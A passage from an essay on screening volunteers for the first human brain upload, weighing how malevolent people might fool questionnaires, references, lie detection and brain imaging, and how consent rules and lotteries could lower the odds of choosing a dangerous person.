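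The example assumes that the test catches 70 percent of dangerous people when they are trying to pass it. If they lie well enough that it catches only 20 percent, 24 of the 30 will get through, and the share of dangerous people will fall only from 3 to 2.7 percent.

The dangerous people who pass the test would also tend to be those best at hiding their character. Suppose that 10 of the 30 dangerous volunteers are skilled at this. The test could catch 70 percent of the 30 by catching 19 of the 20 unskilled ones and only 2 of the 10 skilled ones. Eight of the nine who passed would then be skilled deceivers. They are probably more dangerous than the others, so the test would make a bad choice less likely but more harmful.

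### Could a test be hard to fake?

References are harder to fake than questionnaires because a candidate has to deceive other people over a long period. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former associates about a candidate and perhaps hiring private investigators. They compare this to vetting for a top-secret security clearance in the United States, where investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbors and review psychiatric records. People accept such intrusion because the stakes are high, and the stakes of a first upload are even higher.

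References can be unreliable because a manipulative candidate may have charmed some former associates and could bribe or threaten others. The candidate also usually chooses the referees, so investigators should find people the candidate did not name. Their findings help only if someone acts on them. The companies in Babiak's study kept the highest scorers even though colleagues rated them badly.

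Another option is to use tests that measure behavior without revealing their purpose. According to Althaus and Baumann, the few such tests seem to have low validity. The dice game that predicted absences among Indian nurses is more promising, but it might stop working once people had a strong reason to appear honest. A candidate for uploading who suspected that the organizers were watching for dishonesty would report his rolls truthfully.

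Lie detection would miss people who believe what they say. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of the cult leader Amy Carlson, who seems to have believed most of the time that she was God. If someone like her told an examiner that she wanted to save humanity, even a perfect lie detector would not flag her.

Althaus and Baumann also suggest brain imaging, for example to see whether a person shows pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of someone in pain. The responses might be very hard to fake, but researchers would first have to learn what a dangerous person's brain looks like, and the people they could study would mostly be diagnosed psychopaths, many of them in prison. The resulting test might detect impulsive people who get caught but miss careful ones. Emulation would show a brain in far more detail than any existing scanner, but only after a destructive scan had killed the volunteer.

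Althaus and Baumann give another reason to want an objective test. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but anyone who said so risked reprisals, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A test that everyone trusted would have made the suspicion common knowledge. But a movement devoted to its leader would probably call the test a fraud, and the leader might soon control the people who ran it. A laboratory choosing an upload is in a better position because it can require the test before the candidate has any power or followers.

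### What consent rules out

Plato's solution was to compel good people to rule. Even if that is justified in a city, it would be wrong to force anyone to undergo a scan that destroys the brain. If a lottery or nominating committee picks someone who would rather stay alive, the organizers have to accept the refusal. They also have a practical reason to accept it, because a person killed and copied by force would wake up with a strong grievance and possibly great power.

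Some forms of pressure would be less obvious. A poor volunteer might agree to get money for his children, and a dying one because the laboratory had presented the scan as his only hope. Organizers who wanted meaningful consent would have to turn away some people who said yes. Turning them away might also improve the pool, if it removed volunteers who had greatly overestimated their chance of surviving as an upload.

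Because consent is necessary, organizers can't eliminate self-selection, but they can make refusal less common. If they scanned people only after a natural death, people would give up much less by agreeing, and a wider range of them might agree. In the lottery example, raising acceptance from one in a hundred to one in ten would lower the share of dangerous people from 3 to 2 percent.

They could also separate consent to the scan from any promise of power. For instance, they could invite people to become ordinary uploads with no special authority, and later fill any powerful position by lot from those who had passed the screening. If a thousand people had been scanned, each would have had at most a one in a thousand chance of the position when they agreed. Such a small chance gives someone who mainly wants power little reason to volunteer, but it makes little difference to someone who wants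 to go on living or to help with research. The uploads would also have to consent to the position, and they could decline it without giving up their lives.

These measures work better together. Suppose a tenth of the people invited agree to be scanned, so that 2 percent of those who agree are dangerous. The organizers then apply the test that catches 70 percent of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the rest. If they draw lots among those who pass, the chance of choosing a dangerous person is about 0.7 percent. If a board instead picked the most confident of the keenest volunteers, the chance would be about 6 percent. Both figures depend on invented correlations and an invented test, and the lower one also assumes that the organizers reject even a brilliant candidate who fails the test.
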